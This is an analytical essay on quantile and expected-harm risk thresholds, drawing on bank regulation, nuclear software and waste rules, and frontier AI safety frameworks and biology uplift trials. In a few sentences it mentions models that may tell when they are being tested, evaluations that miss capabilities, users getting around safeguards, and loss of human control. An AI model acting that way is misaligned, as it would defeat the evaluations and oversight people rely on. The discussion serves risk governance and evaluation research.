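The fourth property is that combining two portfolios should never produce more risk than the sum of their separate risks. Value at risk has the first three properties but can violate this one. For example, two independent loans might each have a 4% chance of losing 100. Each alone has a 95% value at risk of 0, because it loses nothing 96% of the time. The chance that neither loses anything is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%, which is below 95%, so the pair has a 95% value at risk of 100.

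A bank that wanted a low value at risk would lend the whole sum to one borrower. It would then have a 4% chance of losing 200, but its value at risk would be 0. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, a talk with the same title as the paper he co-wrote, Heath complains that value at risk can discourage diversification in this way. He adds that a firm can't use it to divide a risk limit among its activities. Ten trading desks with one such loan each would all report a value at risk of 0, but the firm would have a 34% chance of losing at least 100.

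Researchers disagree about how often this matters in practice. *Subadditivity re–examined*, a discussion paper from the Financial Markets Group, finds through theory and simulation that value at risk is subadditive in most practical applications. It concludes that coherence alone is no reason to adopt a more complicated measure. The loan example depends on a loss that is all or nothing and has a probability just under the cut-off. But many catastrophes are like that, and even a quantile that was always subadditive would not show how large the losses beyond it are.

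### Expected shortfall and the data it needs

Expected shortfall at the 95% level is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. It is 133 for the exponential harm and 600 for the Pareto harm. One loan alone has an expected shortfall of 80, because the worst 5% of cases are made up of 4% with a loss of 100 and 1% with no loss. The two loans together have an expected shortfall of about 103, compared with 160 for lending everything to one borrower, so spreading the loans is less risky by this measure.

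The Basel Committee first proposed replacing value at risk with expected shortfall in the *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012). The Basel Committee (2016) adopted the change to capture "tail risk", and its revised standard of 2019 kept it. Banks now report the average loss beyond the 97.5th percentile instead of the loss at the 99th percentile. The Basel Committee said in 2013 that the two levels capture a broadly similar amount of risk. This is true for thin tails. For a bell curve centred on zero, the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations and the 99% value at risk is 2.33. The two figures are 157 and 154 for the exponential harm, but 1,069 and 382 for the Pareto harm. The new measure is therefore only slightly higher than the old one unless a bank's portfolio has a heavy tail.

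However, the bank has to know the shape of the tail to average over it. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 independent observations of the Pareto harm, of which about 50 lie beyond the 95th percentile. The standard error of the estimated exponent is about 0.17, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.87 to 1.53. The average harm beyond the 95th percentile is about 290 if the exponent is 1.53, but infinite if it is 0.87.

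Banks have less data than this. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires them to measure losses over ten-day periods during the most severe 12 months since at least 2007. A year contains only about 25 separate ten-day periods, so on average fewer than one would lie beyond the 97.5th percentile. The rule allows overlapping periods, which raises the number to about six, but all six may include the same few bad days.

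The Basel Committee handles missing data in several ways. Where prices are too scarce to model a risk, the bank must use a stress scenario. If its supervisor finds no scenario acceptable, the bank must assume the maximum possible loss. The Committee prohibits internal models for securitised products, which bundle many loans together, and supplies a standard formula instead.

The Basel Committee still uses quantiles to check banks' models. It compares a bank's daily losses over the past year with the bank's 99% value at risk, because counting the days when losses exceeded that figure is easier than judging whether a handful of extreme losses had the right average size. For the risk that borrowers default, banks calculate a 99.9% value at risk over one year. The Committee acknowledges that nobody can test this figure directly against past losses, and tells banks to rely on methods such as stress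 tests.

### Moving risk past a known cut-off

Once people know which quantile a regulator checks, they can rearrange their risks so that the worst outcomes fall beyond it. Suppose a trader has a limit on 99% value at risk and can sell a contract that earns $1 with 99.2% probability and loses $200 otherwise. The contract loses about 61 cents on average, yet its 99% value at risk is a gain of $1. The trader could sell a million of them, all tied to the same event, and still be within the limit. The 97.5% expected shortfall of that position is about $63 million.

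A bank that looks for the most profitable portfolio within a value-at-risk limit will tend to find one with rare, very large losses, even if it doesn't intend to, because investors usually pay others to bear such losses. The Basel Committee acknowledged that its ten-day value-at-risk rule had "incentivised banks to take on tail risk".

Expected shortfall removes that incentive but not the incentive to seek out risks that the data don't show. Before the 2008 crisis, some structured credit products had very stable prices even though traders and regulators knew the products would be hard to sell. A model based on those prices would have produced a low estimate of risk under either measure. In 2013 the Committee proposed to look for trading desks whose capital was small relative to a simple measure of their size, because a very low ratio suggests that the model is missing some risk.

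Banks could also move an instrument out of the rule's reach. Regulators divide a bank's holdings into a trading book and a banking book, which have different capital requirements. The old boundary between them depended largely on whether the bank said it intended to trade, and some banks exploited this to lower their requirements. The Committee responded by restricting switches between the books. If a permitted switch lowers a bank's capital requirement, the bank must hold the difference as extra capital.

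A regulator in another field can test its own rule the same way, by asking which changes would lower the measured quantile without making anyone safer. Two obvious candidates are replacing frequent small accidents with a rare large one and dividing a project into parts that each meet the threshold separately.

### What a confidence claim implies about the mean

For a single possible catastrophe, the mean probability determines the expected loss. Assessors often give a confidence claim instead, such as being 95% sure that the probability of catastrophe is at most 1 in 10,000. This puts the 95th percentile of their uncertainty at or below 1 in 10,000, but the mean could still be as high as about 5%, because the claim sets no limit on the probability in the other 5% of cases.

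Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out the worst case. Let q be the unknown probability of failure, and suppose the assessor is 1 − x confident that q is no greater than y. The mean of q is highest if the confident share of belief sits exactly at y, and the remaining share x sits at 1, where failure is certain:

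mean of q ≤ (1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy

With x at 0.05 and y at 0.0001, the bound is 0.0501, so the expected probability could be as high as about 5%. It could also be as low as 1 in 200,000, if the probability is most likely zero and otherwise just above 1 in 10,000. Lowering y to one in a billion would leave the upper figure at about 5%, because that figure comes from the assessor's 5% doubt.

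This affected the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The designers originally required that the software in its main protection system fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence showed the software met this requirement. A review found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because the plant could rely more on a simpler backup system, and the regulators accepted the weaker figure.

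Bishop and colleagues recount that people at one stage seemed to argue that they were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000, so they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as the true figure. Under the formula, reasonable confidence is not enough. To guarantee a mean of at most 1 in 1,000, the assessor must be 99.91% confident that the true probability is below 1 in 10,000.

Successful tests lower the worst case quickly. The following bounds are for an assessor who initially claims, with 95% or 99% confidence, that the probability of failure is at most 0.05%:

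| Tests without a failure | Worst-case mean, 95% confidence | Worst-case mean, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.05% | 1.05% |
| 1 | 1.33% | 0.30% |
| 10 | 0.23% | 0.085% |
| 100 | 0.069% | 0.054% |
| 1,000 | 0.052% | 0.050% |

One success rules out the most extreme case, in which failure is certain. But the bound never falls below the original 0.05% unless the assessor also gives some probability to the software having no faults. If that probability is one half, the bound at 95% confidence falls to 0.019% after 1,000 successes.

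The tests have to represent real use, and the testers have to notice every failure. Engineers can meet these requirements for a reactor's protection software by feeding it simulated emergencies, since a failed test harms nobody. They can't gather the same evidence when a failed test would itself be the catastrophe, or when the dangerous conditions have never occurred and nobody knows how to simulate them.

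Even harmless tests can be too slow. It takes 4,602 tests without a failure to claim with 99% confidence that a system's failure rate is no more than 1 in 1,000. Some flight-critical aircraft systems must fail no more than once in a billion hours. To support that claim at the same confidence, a single system would have to run for about 525,000 years without a failure. Bishop and colleagues cite *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) on requirements so demanding that nobody may ever be able to make a convincing claim of high confidence that a system meets them.

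The 5% figure is an upper bound that assumes disaster is certain if the claim of 1 in 10,000 is wrong, and few assessors who doubt the claim believe that. They can narrow the range by estimating how high the probability might be if the claim is wrong. If it would then average 1%, the overall mean is about 0.06%, still six times the original claim. If they say only that they are also 99.9% sure the probability is below 1%, the worst-case mean drops from 5% to 0.16%. A second percentile can therefore lower the bound a lot, although Bishop and colleagues warn that experts are very poor at estimating extreme tails.

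### Limits at several probabilities

A regulator can also set more than one limit on the harm itself. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Containment requirements* (40 CFR 191.13) set two for the disposal of spent nuclear fuel and other highly radioactive waste. A repository's total releases over 10,000 years must have less than one chance in 10 of exceeding a set quantity, and less than one chance in 1,000 of exceeding ten times that quantity.

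The two limits together restrict the shape of the tail. A Pareto release that just meets the first limit will meet the second only if its exponent is at least 2, which makes a release ten times larger at least a hundred times less likely. If the release limit were 100, both harms in the earlier table would meet the first limit. The exponential harm would also easily meet the second, but the Pareto harm would not, because its chance of exceeding 1,000 is about 1 in 317.

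Beyond ten times the release limit, the rule again doesn't restrict the size of a release. This gap matters less for a repository than for many other hazards, because the site can't release more than it contains. If the largest possible release is 1,000 times the limit, the first condition alone allows an expected release of up to 101 times the limit. Adding the second condition reduces that maximum to 2.9 times.

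The rule also specifies how to handle uncertainty about the probabilities. Analysts draw many sets of values for the uncertain inputs, and for each set they plot a curve showing the chance of exceeding each level of release. The Code of Federal Regulations requires at least 95% statistical confidence that the *mean* of these curves meets the limits. Taking the mean averages over the uncertain probabilities, which is how expected utility theory treats them. The 95% covers only the error from using a limited number of curves, so analysts can meet it by running the model more times without learning more about the site. A separate requirement sets the minimum number of curves, which is 299 if the draws are independent, and applicants have to show the full range of curves.

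The Code of Federal Regulations' *NRC and EPA Requirements for Postclosure Repository Performance* describes an earlier proposal that sorted releases into classes by probability, with boundaries at 1% and 0.01%. If officials had applied it to each release separately, an applicant could have moved a release with a 2% chance into a less likely class by splitting it into three scenarios, each with a chance below 1%. The final rule prevents this by covering cumulative releases from all significant processes and events.

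The Code of Federal Regulations requires a "reasonable expectation" of compliance over 10,000 years rather than complete assurance, because substantial uncertainty is inevitable over such a long period. Estimating a one-in-1,000 chance over that time still relies on judgements about geology, future drilling and much else, which nobody can check against a record.

### Capping the average

A cap on expected harm also limits the chance of large harms, and the limit is tighter for larger harms. If harm can't be negative, the chance that it reaches any positive level t is at most the mean divided by t, a result called Markov's inequality. With a cap of 40 on the mean, the chance of a harm of 1,000 or more can't exceed 4%, and the chance of 40,000 or more can't exceed 0.1%. A quantile threshold doesn't limit the mean.

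The rules treat the two harms from the first table quite differently. If harm grows in proportion to an activity's size, the largest permitted sizes, as multiples of the original, are:

| Rule | Exponential | Pareto, exponent 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile at most 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| At most 1 in 10 above 100, and 1 in 1,000 above 1,000 | 1.30 | 0.38 |
| 95% expected shortfall at most 100 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
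| Mean at most 40 | 1.20 | 0.81 |

The levels in each row are arbitrary, so the useful comparison is between the columns. Expected shortfall separates the two harms most sharply, because it depends only on the tail. Capping it also keeps the 95th percentile at or below the same level, since the average of the worst 5% of losses can't be lower than the 95th percentile. A cap on the mean doesn't do this at the levels shown. The exponential activity could grow by a fifth without exceeding the cap, and its 95th percentile would rise to 120. A regulator who caps the mean and wants to prevent frequent moderate breaches as well as rare enormous ones therefore also needs a quantile threshold.

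Both kinds of average depend on the tail of the distribution, which analysts know least about, and a party that wants approval can argue that the tail is thinner. Two or three limits at stated probabilities are easier to audit, because analysts can check each one separately against a particular level of harm. Their weakness is that someone still has to decide how far into the tail to set limits.

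### Ruling out irreversible harm

Some harms, such as the extinction of a species, can't be undone, and a decision-maker may refuse to weigh them against benefits. Taken literally, this refusal means no benefit could justify any increase in the chance of such an outcome. But almost every option, including doing nothing, carries some chance of it. An official who applied the rule strictly would give up any benefit to reduce the chance from two in a billion to one in a billion.

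The official could instead set a maximum chance of the harm, which is another quantile threshold with a very strict tolerance. Because yearly chances compound, the limit should cover the whole period of concern, as the radioactive-waste standard does.

A more workable approach is to limit the largest possible harm, so that less depends on its estimated probability. A repository's operator can limit how much waste it stores, and a bank can limit how much it lends to any one borrower. Caps like these also bound expected harm, as the waste example showed. The whaling commission's 54% cut-off is a related safeguard because it stops the catch long before extinction is likely.

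Even in ordinary years, such limits make the bank turn away good borrowers and keep the whalers in port. They also work only if the harm has a known maximum or gives measurable warning early enough for people to stop the activity.

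## How AI safety frameworks treat uncertain estimates of harm

Twelve of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published safety frameworks, which are policies for finding and controlling catastrophic risks. The companies use what their models can do as a measurable warning of these risks. A typical framework names a dangerous capability, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. Few frameworks specify what chance of harm the company would accept.

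### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be, from capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do before extra safety measures become necessary. A quantile threshold on harm is a type of risk threshold, while capability thresholds are proxies for risk thresholds.

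*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the fullest comparison of company policies, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. No company stated its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, and all twelve scored below 25% for defining a tolerance at all. A few define part of a threshold. OpenAI and xAI, for example, in effect set the limit L but not the tolerance p. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. For misuse, xAI's figures are more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage.

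The capability thresholds are often vague too. Most companies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. OpenAI is more exact about AI that improves itself. Its threshold is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. For models that speed up AI research, Google DeepMind used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example, but its newer framework refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

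The scores call for some caution because Stelling and several colleagues worked at SaferAI, which had proposed the standard they scored against and had helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework. A low score partly measures distance from SaferAI's proposal. But anyone can check whether a framework contains a probability without relying on the scores.

Companies have practical reasons to base thresholds on capabilities. They can test a model before release, but there are few past incidents from which to estimate harm. Koessler and colleagues also point out that the necessary knowledge is divided. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on malicious actors and society's weak points. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve frameworks would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and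 evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that better methods for analysing and evaluating risk may not exist yet.

Risk can still be much higher or lower than a capability threshold implies. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, object that such thresholds mostly capture whether a harm is possible and neglect the circumstances that make it likely. Risk rises if more criminals acquire the skill to exploit a model and falls if hospitals and power companies improve their defences, even though the model's test scores stay the same. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for tracking such outside changes. Thresholds for different dangers may also imply very different levels of risk, and nobody would notice without risk estimates.

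### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk tolerance

Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which would still guide daily decisions. A company or regulator first decides what likelihood and severity of harm is acceptable. Analysts then build a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI system's capability to an injury or loss. Finally, they look for the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and for safeguards that would bring the risk back under it.

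*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more demanding version, with a numerical tolerance ideally set by regulators through a democratic process. Where severity is hard to quantify, a described scenario can replace the amount of harm, but the probability should still be a number. One example allows at most a 10% chance each year that someone damages critical infrastructure with the help of a large language model.

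They then link the tolerance, the model's capability and the strength of the safeguards, so that fixing any two determines the third. In their invented example, a model that solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, would need a specified level of security to keep the chance of a $500 million loss below 1% a year. (As printed, the example limits the chance of damage *below* $500 million, which is presumably a slip.) A developer that can't reach the required level of safeguards has to stop development until it can.

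Developers could treat the tolerance as a budget and divide it among dangers. This works for probabilities, though generally not for percentiles of harm, because the chance of at least one breach can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. A developer that allots 0.6% a year to cyberattacks and 0.4% to biological weapons therefore keeps the chance of either at or below 1%, however the two are related. The budget also has to cover the whole industry, because Campos and colleagues define tolerance as the total risk that society accepts from AI. If ten companies each used up a 10% yearly tolerance for attacks on infrastructure, and the attacks were independent, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 65%.

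Choosing the period over which to measure risk is harder for AI than for older technologies. Aviation regulators count risk per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues suggest 12 months for AI because it fits the business cycle, but note that someone might need several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help, a harm that a 12-month period would miss.

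The two proposals differ most on how binding the numbers should be. Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates are too unreliable to determine decisions alone, so they want risk thresholds only to inform them. For example, a company whose estimate exceeded the threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. They would also let a company keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax, if the capability is very useful or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. This exception gives up much of the benefit of setting limits in advance, which they want because a company will be tempted to decide afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. A company in that position can usually find a reason to distrust an estimate it doesn't like. Requiring it to notify a regulator would be a better use of an uncertain estimate, because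 exceeding the threshold would have a fixed consequence without forcing a ban.

### Mean uplift or its upper bound

Neither proposal specifies which quantile of an uncertain estimate to compare with the threshold. Campos and colleagues come closest, by asking for tests designed to give an upper bound on a model's capability. If analysts then make a cautious guess at each later step towards harm, the caution will compound as it did in the old pesticide calculations, and nobody will know which percentile the final figure represents.

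*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) addresses uncertainty in estimates of uplift, which is how much better people perform a dangerous task with a model's help than without it. A developer may check either that the mean uplift is below the threshold or that the upper end of its confidence interval is.

The choice matters most when a trial is small. Suppose the threshold is an uplift of 10 percentage points, and two trials both measure 6 points. The second has about eleven times as many participants, so its interval is narrower. A third test, which developers might be tempted to use, asks only whether the uplift was statistically significant:

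| Test | Small trial, interval −4 to 16 | Large trial, interval 3 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| No statistically significant uplift | passes | fails |
| Mean below 10 | passes | passes |
| Upper end of interval below 10 | fails | passes |

Under the significance test, a developer benefits from running a small trial, much as companies benefited from testing few animals under the old method for finding a "safe" dose. The mean test gives a developer little reason to run a larger trial. If the upper end of the estimate must be within the limit, a developer can show that a moderately helpful model qualifies only by running a large trial.

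In a footnote, Raman and colleagues say that if the interval overlaps the threshold, the developer should do more work with a larger sample. This nearly removes the choice they offer, because the developer can pass without more testing only if the upper end of the interval is below the threshold. The small trial passes on the mean, but its interval overlaps the threshold, so the developer would have to continue testing.

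A larger sample reduces only the sampling error. It doesn't correct for participants who were less skilled than real attackers, or for testers who failed to bring out the model's full capabilities. Ziosi and colleagues describe evaluations that gave models less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users might have. An interval of 3 to 9 points can therefore be precise but much too low. It also covers only performance on a task, so someone still has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how much harm they would do.

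### What the current rules say about uncertainty

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring an allowance for such errors. Its AI Act lets developers of general-purpose models that it treats as posing systemic risk show compliance by signing a code of practice. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the code requires a safety margin in the thresholds developers use to accept or reject a risk. The margin must allow for the possibility that a model improves after its assessment, that the assessment missed some of the model's capabilities, and that users get around the safeguards.

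A margin that grew with these uncertainties would work like a quantile threshold, but a fixed margin would not, because it gives less assurance when the estimate is less certain. The code lets developers choose the size of the margin. It also accepts risk estimates in many forms, from a probability distribution to a single word such as "moderate", which has no percentiles. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often fail to include a margin at all.

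Raman and colleagues suggest more concrete margins. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run and alter it, could set the threshold halfway to the skill of a human expert. The developer would also ignore safeguards when applying some thresholds, because users can bypass or remove almost all safeguards. These margins are easy to apply, but like other fixed safety factors, they leave the remaining risk unknown.

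OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deals with uncertainty mainly through the quality of its tests. According to Stelling and colleagues, the company aims for evaluations with "high precision and high recall". High precision means that most of the models a test flags have the capability being tested for, and high recall means that the test flags most of the models that have it. Lowering the score at which a given test flags a model usually improves recall but reduces precision. The choice of score depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, which Koessler and colleagues call one of the main value judgements in setting any threshold. Aiming for both high precision and high recall doesn't settle that judgement. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains.

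Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, removed the company's commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length, which other companies had not done when they loosened their frameworks. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on published Risk Reports and plans for improving safety. A report can describe uncertainty much better than a pass-or-fail threshold can. But if no estimate in the report would oblige the company to stop, readers can't tell from it how much risk the company will tolerate.

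Several frameworks also allow the limit to change. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy said that the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without them, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. Google DeepMind added a similar provision, and Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but over a series of releases, each company can add a little risk to a baseline that the others have just raised. If every release may add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, ten releases can add ten points without anyone breaking a rule. This is why Ziosi and colleagues worry about companies measuring risk against shifting baselines. A limit on total risk would prevent this accumulation.

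### When a company "cannot rule out" a capability

Some companies are more cautious when tests are inconclusive. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework, for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). OpenAI reached a firm conclusion only on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra its first model at that level.

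Anthropic had reasoned the same way in May 2025, when it applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model needed them. Its policy at the time explicitly required the company to act as though a model had passed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it.

This looks like a quantile threshold applied to capability. Suppose evaluators consider a capability ruled out when they think the probability that the model has passed the threshold is at most 5%. That is the same as requiring the 95th percentile of their distribution for the model's capability to be within the threshold. If "ruled out" meant a probability of exactly zero, this would be a worst-case rule, and hardly any advanced model could pass. Some positive probability must therefore count as small enough, but neither company's statement gave one.

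The practice can also be read as a burden-of-proof rule, under which the developer has to supply evidence of safety and the model gets stronger safeguards if that evidence is inadequate. The two readings can lead to different decisions. Suppose testers have barely examined one model, but it closely resembles earlier, harmless ones, so evaluators put r at 3%. A second model came close to the threshold during months of testing, and they put r at 8%. With a 5% cut-off, the quantile test clears the first model and stops the second. A burden-of-proof rule would stop the first because its developer hasn't tested it enough. It might clear the second if reviewers thought the tests were thorough and the model had stayed below the threshold in all of them.

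What companies do now is better described as assigning a burden of proof, because they act when tests fail to settle the question and they don't calculate r. But courts pair a burden of proof with a standard of proof, such as "beyond reasonable doubt", which sets how convincing the evidence has to be. "Cannot rule out" puts the burden on the developer but leaves out the standard, which a stated quantile would provide.

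Without a numerical standard, the rule can weaken unnoticed. The evaluators who decide whether a capability has been ruled out work for the company that wants to release the model, and they could come to accept a 10% doubt where they once accepted 2%. A stated figure would at least permit an audit. If evaluators are well calibrated and rule out a capability only when they put its probability at 5% or less, no more than about one in twenty of the models they clear should later turn out to have had it. Each company releases only a few major models a year, so collecting enough cases to check this would take a long time, and testers would have to keep examining models after clearing them.

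The frameworks are also less cautious about safeguards than about capabilities. Once a company assumes that a model is dangerous, it must decide whether its safeguards are good enough to release the model, and the frameworks require much less evidence for this decision. Stelling and colleagues found no company that proved its safeguards met its own thresholds. None set a measurable target for them, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. A consistent rule would put the burden of proof on the developer both when judging whether a model is dangerous and when judging whether its safeguards are good enough.

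This second stage will matter more as models improve. Ruling out a capability gets harder when a model does well on every available test, or when it may be able to tell that it is being tested. Campos and colleagues expect capability tests to become insufficient beyond some level of capability, and developers will then need positive evidence that a model able to cause great harm won't do so. If no leading company can rule out the highest level for its newest models, the threshold no longer distinguishes between them, and safety depends on the safeguards.

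### The case against a stated number

Critics say numerical tolerances make guesses look accurate. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and mislead people who use it to compare dangers or divide resources among them. The problem is worst for harms with no history, such as the loss of human control over an AI system. Google DeepMind gave a similar reason for not attaching acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misaligned AI, which it called exploratory.

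This is a good argument against publishing a single number for the risk, but a weaker one against stating a tolerance. A tolerance of 1% is a decision about how much risk to accept, not a measurement. The false precision comes from the risk estimate compared with it, which analysts can report as a range or as several experts' separate distributions. If the estimates run from 0.01% to 20%, comparing them with a 1% tolerance shows that the evidence can't settle whether the risk is acceptable. A capability threshold depends on equally uncertain beliefs about harm, but readers can't see them.

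Conflicts of interest are a more serious obstacle. When a company estimates the risk of its own product, a numerical limit gives it a reason to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes a low estimate easy to defend. Koessler and colleagues concede this and suggest that regulators check the estimates, that companies bring in outside assessors, and that different assessors estimate separate steps of a scenario. For a biological attack, the steps might be forming the idea, acquiring the agent, multiplying it, preparing it for use and releasing it.

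Dividing the estimate among several assessors makes it harder for any one of them to aim for a particular total, but it doesn't remove a bias they share. If the overall estimate is the product of five steps and each assessor lowers their answer by a fifth, the result is about a third of what it should be. Checks by a regulator look more useful, especially as the government holds half of the relevant information. US fisheries law created a similar arrangement by assigning the estimate and the tolerance to different bodies.

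The law may also discourage companies from being specific. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. A promise to keep a risk below 1% a year gives the state something to check, unlike a promise to keep it "acceptable". Specific tolerances are therefore likely to remain rare unless regulators require them from every company.

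The last objection is that a number hides value judgements about how much a life is worth, whose benefits count and how cautious to be. Existing limits show how far these judgements can differ. Koessler and colleagues cite UK rules on transporting dangerous substances that allow a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, and Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels that allow a chance of one in 100 billion. The Swiss limit is 100,000 times stricter, and no measurement could show which country is right.

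Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements whenever they release a model, and that a published tolerance lets other people dispute them. That reply is convincing only if the company also publishes what the number covers. A 1% tolerance means very different things depending on whether it counts only deliberate attacks or accidents too, and whether it covers all the risk or only what one model adds. Regulators have the best claim to make those choices, because the people who would bear the harm have no say in a company's decisions. In US aviation, the regulator already sets the acceptable rate of fatal crashes rather than leaving it to aircraft makers.

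## Applying a quantile threshold to AI deployment and training

Even if a regulator set a risk tolerance for AI, a developer would need a distribution of harm to compare with it. Experiments on people, repeated model tests and expert estimates can now provide rough distributions for a few decisions. In most of these cases, the choice of what to measure affects the answer more than the choice of quantile.

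### Deciding whether to release a model

A developer might worry that a model will help untrained people do dangerous biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public experiment on this question. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices had eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the leading AI models of the time as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

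The preregistered main outcome was the share of people who completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This result gives no sign that AI helped, but it is only weak evidence that it didn't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, the experiment had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

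Hong and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less trust than the planned one, but it provides a distribution for the size of the effect.

Suppose the developer's limit is an uplift of 2, meaning that AI may at most double a novice's chance of success. A lognormal distribution with the same 95% interval has a median of 1.39 and a log standard deviation of 0.32. It gives about a 13% chance that the true uplift is above 2, so the decision depends on the tolerance:

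| Tolerance | Quantile of uplift | Against a limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 | passes |
| 10% | 2.1 | fails |
| 5% | 2.4 | fails |

The decision also depends on how the developer measures uplift. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems that they could solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Fitting a lognormal distribution to each published interval gives:

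| Measure of uplift | Estimate and 95% interval | Chance of exceeding 2 | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing all three core laboratory tasks, as observed | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 6% | 1.7 |
| The core laboratory tasks, from the statistical model | 1.32 (0.69–2.35) | 7% | 1.9 |
| A typical laboratory task, from the statistical model | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) | 13% | 2.1 |
| Accuracy on computer-based problems | 4.16 (2.63–6.87) | 99.9% | 5.8 |

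The first row treats a confidence interval as a distribution for the true uplift, which is only roughly right. At a 10% tolerance, the developer could release the model under the first two measures but not under the third, although all three come from the same trial. No realistic tolerance would permit a release under the fourth.

Each measure leaves something out. Solving problems at a computer doesn't require the manual skill that laboratory work does, so the fourth measure probably overstates how much AI would help with a whole project. The laboratory trial supplied materials and equipment that an attacker would have to obtain. A developer should therefore choose the measure before seeing any results, for the same reason that managers should set the tolerance first.

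Safeguards could still make a release acceptable. The models in the laboratory trial ran without safety classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests. If filters kept some novices from getting any help, the average gain across all novices would shrink in proportion. To bring the 90th percentile down to 2, the filters would have to stop about one novice in ten on the typical-task measure, but about four in five on the computer-based measure.

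### What an uplift of two means for harm

A limit on uplift is only a stand-in for a limit on harm, and the figure of 2 was arbitrary. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* offers one way to connect uplift to harm. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median respondent gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median rose to 0.7% when respondents were asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which AI raised success from 5% to 25%.

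If the yearly chance rises in a straight line between those two points, doubling success from 5% to 10% would add about 0.1 percentage points to it. The expected harm from that increase would be at least 100 deaths or $1 billion a year. A regulator who accepted this could adopt a limit of 2, and one who accepted only half as much would set the limit at 1.5.

This conversion is very rough. The respondents said how a trial result would change their forecasts, which isn't quite the same as how much harm the uplift would cause. They also disagreed widely. The middle half of their original forecasts spanned a factor of 200, from 0.005% to 1%, while the 95% interval for uplift on a typical task spans a factor of only 3.5. More laboratory trials would narrow the uplift estimate, but most of the uncertainty about harm would remain.

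### How quickly the estimate goes out of date

The estimate of 1.42 describes models from mid-2025. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems and whose staff helped run it. Staff at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND later studied the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so a repeat of the trial could find more uplift.

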